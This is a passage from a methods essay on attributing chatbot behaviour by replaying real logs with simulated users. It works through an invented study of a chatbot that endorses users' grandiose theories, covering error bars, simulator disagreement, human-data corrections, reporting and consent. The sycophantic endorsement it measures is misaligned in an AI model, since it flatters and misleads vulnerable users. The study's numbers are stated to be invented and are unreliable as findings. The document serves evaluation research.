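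A pattern that appears with every simulator may still come from a habit the simulators share, like the common errors Zerhoudi found among simulated survey respondents. The four models that reached spiritual bliss in Lopez-Sola and colleagues' conversations come from four different developers. A researcher who used all four as simulators might see every replay end in mysticism and wrongly conclude that the target model was responsible. Including a simulator such as Grok 4.3, whose conversations with itself usually end differently, would help avoid this mistake.

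## A worked example: from a set of logs to a verdict

The study in this section and all its numbers are invented. A researcher has logs from a chatbot, model A, that often endorses grand claims like the bookkeeper's theory of gravity. The researcher wants to know whether the endorsements are due to the model or to the people who bring it such claims.

The pattern is that the assistant endorses a grand claim within 20 turns. The researcher draws users at random from the logs, because picking the worst conversations would inflate model A's rate. Their opening messages alone determine how they are sorted into 200 type S users, who open with a grand theory, and 200 type N users, who don't. Two simulators from different model families then each play all 400 users, once with model A and once with another chatbot, model B. The user profiles given to the simulators contain nothing from after the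 opening message. One judge model labels both the logs and the 1,600 simulated conversations, and people check a sample of its labels.

| | S with A | N with A | S with B | N with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator 1 | 60% | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| Simulator 2 | 45% | 15% | 40% | 10% |
| Real users | 48% | 12% | no data | no data |

With model A, the user effect is 60 − 30 = 30 points in simulator 1 and 45 − 15 = 30 points in simulator 2. Both simulators also give 30 points with model B. In the logs, the user effect is 48 − 12 = 36 points. Although the simulators give the same user effect, their model effects differ, at 20 points in simulator 1 and only 5 points in simulator 2 for both types of user.

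### Counting users, not conversations

Another 400 users would have given slightly different percentages. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies between samples, and the range within two standard errors of the result usually contains the true value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error for a share p among n users as √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 3.5 percentage points for 60% of 200 users.

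The model effect averages the two types of user, so its standard error combines four cells. For simulator 1, with p(1 − p) for each cell inside the bracket,

SE = ½ × √[(0.24 + 0.21 + 0.24 + 0.09) / 200] = 0.031

or 3.1 points. For simulator 2 it is 3.0 points. The two model effects differ by 15 points, with a standard error of √(3.1² + 3.0²) = 4.3, and chance rarely produces a gap that large. The user effect in the logs has a standard error of 4.2 points, so the difference between 36 and 30 could easily be chance.

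In these formulas, n is the number of users. If the researcher runs every simulated user ten times and treats the 2,000 conversations in the first cell as independent, the standard error appears to fall from 3.5 points to 1.1. But ten conversations with the same profile tend to be alike. If lasting differences between users account for 30% of the variation, the correct figure is 2.1 points, nearly twice as large. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for that grouping tripled the standard error.

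As a simple safeguard, the researcher can resample users, drawing 200 type S and 200 type N users with replacement, keeping all of each user's conversations with both models and both simulators, and recalculating the effects. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the effects vary. It also accounts for the fact that the same users were paired with both models. If users' results with A and B correlate at 0.3, the standard error of simulator 1's model effect falls from 3.1 to 2.6 points.

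Setting the simulator's temperature to zero, so that each user always behaves the same way, is no substitute for repeated runs. Miller shows that this can increase the differences between test items and shift the average.

### Two simulators are a small sample

More users would make each simulator's answer more precise, but wouldn't reduce the gap between 20 and 5. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analyses the same problem in language models that judge benchmark answers. Some judges favour particular chatbots more than other judges do, and only adding judges reduces the resulting error. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, one judge needed 153 questions to be as reliable as two judges with 30. The problem nearly disappeared when judges compared two answers side by side, so its size depends on the method. The same algebra applies to simulators, but the numbers may be different.

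The two model effects average 12.5 points, with a standard error of about 2 points if the conclusion covers only these two simulators. If it covers simulators in general, the standard error must include the spread between the two, which raises it to 7.5 points. Unlimited users would reduce that only to 7.2 points, while ten simulators that varied as much as these two would reduce it to 3.4.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats deliberately chosen judge models as fixed, while Anand treats them as a sample from a larger group. Anand's choice seems better for attributing a pattern, because the two particular simulators are not of interest in themselves. Even 7.5 points is optimistic, since two values give very little information about how much simulators vary. The textbook 95% interval from two values would be 12.5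 ± 95 points, which is too wide to be useful.

The judge adds uncertainty too. In a safety benchmark that Messing examined, differences between judges were the largest source of variance, at 44%, while prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts nearly halved the standard error but cost nine times as much. Adding more prompts and eight repetitions reduced it by another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. A researcher with money left over should therefore probably spend it on a third simulator or a second judge before a tenth run of the same conversation.

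Some effects do hold across simulators. Phan and colleagues tested agents with nine simulated users, and agents trained with the team's own simulator outscored those trained with GPT-5.5 with all nine. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), researchers replaced the usual simulator with three others, and letting a simulated user take part in a task still raised success by an average of 19.4 points. If our two simulators had both given 20 points, the case against model A would be stronger, although they could still share an error.

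### What the logs can correct

The logs show that, with model A, Simulator 1 is 12 points too high for type S users and 18 too high for type N, or 15 on average. Simulator 2 is 3 points too low for S and 3 too high for N, so its average error is zero.

It would be tempting to discard simulator 1 and report a model effect of 5 points. But the error in a simulated model effect depends on both models:

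simulated effect = true effect + (error with A − error with B)

An error that is the same with both models cancels out. If simulator 1 is also 15 points too high with B, its 20-point effect is exactly right. Simulator 2 would then be misleading. It gives the same rates as simulator 1 with B, so it would have a 15-point error with B and no average error with A. If the rates with B are accurate, the true effect is 5 points and simulator 1 is wrong only with A. One of the simulators must have an error that changes between the models, but we can't tell which one from the logs.

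Such changes are likely in practice. Huang's simulated user was much less realistic with a flattering chatbot than with a careful one, so if A flatters more than B, a simulator may well make different errors with each.

The researcher could assume that the error is the same with both models and subtract it from the rates with B. For simulator 1's type N users, this gives 10 − 18 = −8%, which is impossible. Chance could account for part of that, but the assumption looks doubtful. The researcher could instead assume that the simulator multiplies the odds of the pattern by the same factor with both models. Simulator 1's corrected rates with B are then 29% for S and 3% for N, and the model effect is about 14 points. Simulator 2's effect stays near 5. The logs are the same in each case, so whether the estimate for simulator 1 is 20 or 14 points depends entirely on the assumption.

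Zerhoudi tested such an assumption in simulated surveys. Using the average error from seven countries to correct the results for five others reduced the error in those five from 19 to 13 percentage points. This worked because much of the error was the same in every country, which Zerhoudi could confirm with human answers from all 12. Our researcher has human data for only one chatbot, so can't check whether the error is similar for others.

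Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, make the same point about experiments, where a correction can pass every test on past treatments and still fail on a new one. Their simulation illustrates this only weakly, because the correction missed the old treatment's effect by 0.12 and the new one's by 0.14. They also applied the method to real headline tests with human results for both conditions. A language model's raw predictions recovered 39% of the effect of phrasing a headline as a question, and the best correction recovered 68%. The remaining gap was within the margin of error.

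The verdict on the users is fairly firm, because real people show the user effect directly with model A and both simulators reproduce it. For model B, the evidence comes only from simulators. The user effect is a difference between two types of people, who may differ in more than their opening message, so it doesn't show what would happen if the same person held back their theory.

The model effect is undecided. It could be 20 points, 5 points or something else. If both simulators understate B's rate by more than 5 points, B is worse than A.

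### What people talking to model B would add

A small human sample would help more than another thousand simulations. Suppose 100 people who already use B, 50 of each type, each donate a conversation, and B endorses a grand claim in 13 of the 50 type S conversations. That rate is 26%, with a standard error of 6.2 points, so the simulated rate of 40% looks too high.

The researcher can sharpen this estimate with simulations. Simulator 1 plays a copy of each of the 50 people in a conversation with B, and the pattern appears for 22 of the copies, or 44%. Among the 200 simulated type S users in the main study, it was 40%. The 50 donors may therefore be slightly more prone to the pattern than usual, which would make the human average a little too high. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, give the formula for this adjustment, known as prediction-powered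 inference:

estimate = Y − λ × (f₁ − f₂)

Here Y is the human average, f₁ is the average for those people's copies, and f₂ is the average for the larger simulated group. The number λ determines how much the simulations count. With λ = 1,

26 − (44 − 40) = 22%

This removes the simulator's average error, whatever its size, but the standard error rises to 8.1 points, which is worse than ignoring the simulations. The best λ depends on how well each copy predicts its own person. Suppose 10 of the 13 people with the pattern have copies that show it too, which makes the correlation about 0.39. The best λ is then 0.28:

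26 − 0.28 × (44 − 40) = 24.9%

The standard error is now 5.8 points, about what 57 people would give without any simulations. The 250 simulated conversations therefore helped as much as adding 14% more people, which is a typical gain. In one experiment that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human decisions was as informative as having at most 11,275 human decisions. Running each copy several times and averaging the results would help, because one conversation is a noisy prediction of another.

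Almost all of the improvement over the original study comes from the 50 people. Researchers often use human results to justify a simulator and then leave them out of the main analysis. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) instead recommends using human ratings as the main data and automated ones as a supplement, which also suits replays. Kirk and colleagues' experiment with simulated twins shows that pairing human and simulated data is feasible.

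If B endorsed a claim for 3 of the 50 type N users (6%), its average across the two types would be about 15%, compared with A's average of 30% in the logs. The model effect would be 14.5 points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 22. The researcher could say that A endorses grand claims more often than B does, but not whether the difference is closer to 10 points or 20.

This assumes that B's donors resemble A's users, which they may not. Suppose half of A's type S users have theories about physics, but 40 of the 50 donors do. The pattern appears for 12 of those 40 and for one of the other ten. A doubly robust estimate combines predictions with weights:

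estimate = average of m over A's users + average of w × (Y − m) over B's donors

The prediction m comes from a person's characteristics and their simulated copy, and Y is what happened to the real person. The weight w shows how much more common such people are among A's users than among the donors. It is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for physics theories and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for the rest. If m is 45% for physics and 35% for other subjects, it averages 40% over A's users. The real rates are 30% and 10%, so the predictions are 15 and 25 points too high, and

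40 − (40 × 0.625 × 15 + 10 × 2.5 × 25) / 50 = 20%

With enough data, the estimate is right if either the predictions or the weights are right. Here the estimated rate with B falls from 25% to 20%, though half of that estimate depends on ten people.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) developed such an estimator in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* to combine human ratings with simulated ones. They tested it on conversations that people had rated for harm, using a sample whose raters and content differed from the target population. Its 95% intervals contained the true average 86% of the time, compared with 1% for an ordinary prediction-powered method. Most of the simulated ratings were human ratings with artificial errors added, so the advantage might be smaller with real simulators.

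The method also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would give the same results in both groups. That assumption could hold for two groups who both use B, but the method can't turn conversations with A into evidence about B, because the chatbot has changed.

### What to report

In an audit of 628 papers, Anand found that researchers stated whether they had run an evaluation more than once in fewer than a quarter. Readers of a replay study need at least the following:

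- How the researcher obtained and selected the logs
- The definition of the pattern, who or what labelled it, and how often people agreed with the labels
- What each profile contains and which part of the log it comes from
- The version, prompt and settings of every model, the dates, and whether the target ran in an app or through an API
- The numbers of users and runs per user, the turn limit, and any conversations left out
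- The rate in every cell for each simulator, with standard errors based on users
- The results of the same-model replay and of any negative controls
- Which cells contain human data, and the estimates before and after any correction
- What the people in the logs and the human sample agreed to

The sixth and eighth items matter most for the invented study. Averaging the two simulators' model effects to 12.5 points would hide both their disagreement and the lack of human data with B.

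### Consent and risk

Someone who donates a log to help researchers understand what happened has not necessarily agreed to be simulated. Researchers could run the simulation through the worst weeks of that person's life a thousand times. The consent form should include separate questions about simulating the person and about training a simulator on the log. If the person withdraws, the researcher can delete their profile but can't easily remove their messages from a trained model.

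Removing names may not make a log anonymous, because an unusual idea, such as a home-made theory of gravity, can identify the person who came up with it. Logs also contain details about relatives and friends who never agreed to share them. A researcher who sends a log to a commercial simulator passes these details to another company, possibly the one whose chatbot is under investigation. Running an open model locally avoids that. Anyone who donated a log while still in a spiral should be able to reconsider later.

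The results can also hurt people in the logs, who might read a user effect of 36 points as a finding that the episode was their own fault, even though the figure describes two groups. The researcher should explain to participants that a large user effect doesn't excuse the chatbot, since a model can be at fault for how it treats the people most likely to believe it.

A study should not put people through a spiral again, even if they volunteer. Assigning new volunteers to A or B at random would give the cleanest comparison, but the most informative volunteers would have a grand theory of their own, and some would talk to a chatbot that encourages it. Donated conversations with B carry much less risk because they have already happened. If there are too few, volunteers could discuss a harmless subject, though the result might not apply to theories that people care about.

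Persson and colleagues suggest choosing the size of a human study by weighing the drawbacks of including each participant against the consequences of a wrong decision. Here, those drawbacks include the chance of harming the participant. The researcher can reduce that chance considerably by stopping each conversation as soon as the assistant makes its first endorsement, then explaining to the volunteer what the assistant did. Stopping there would not change the result, because the pattern is the assistant's first endorsement within 20 turns.
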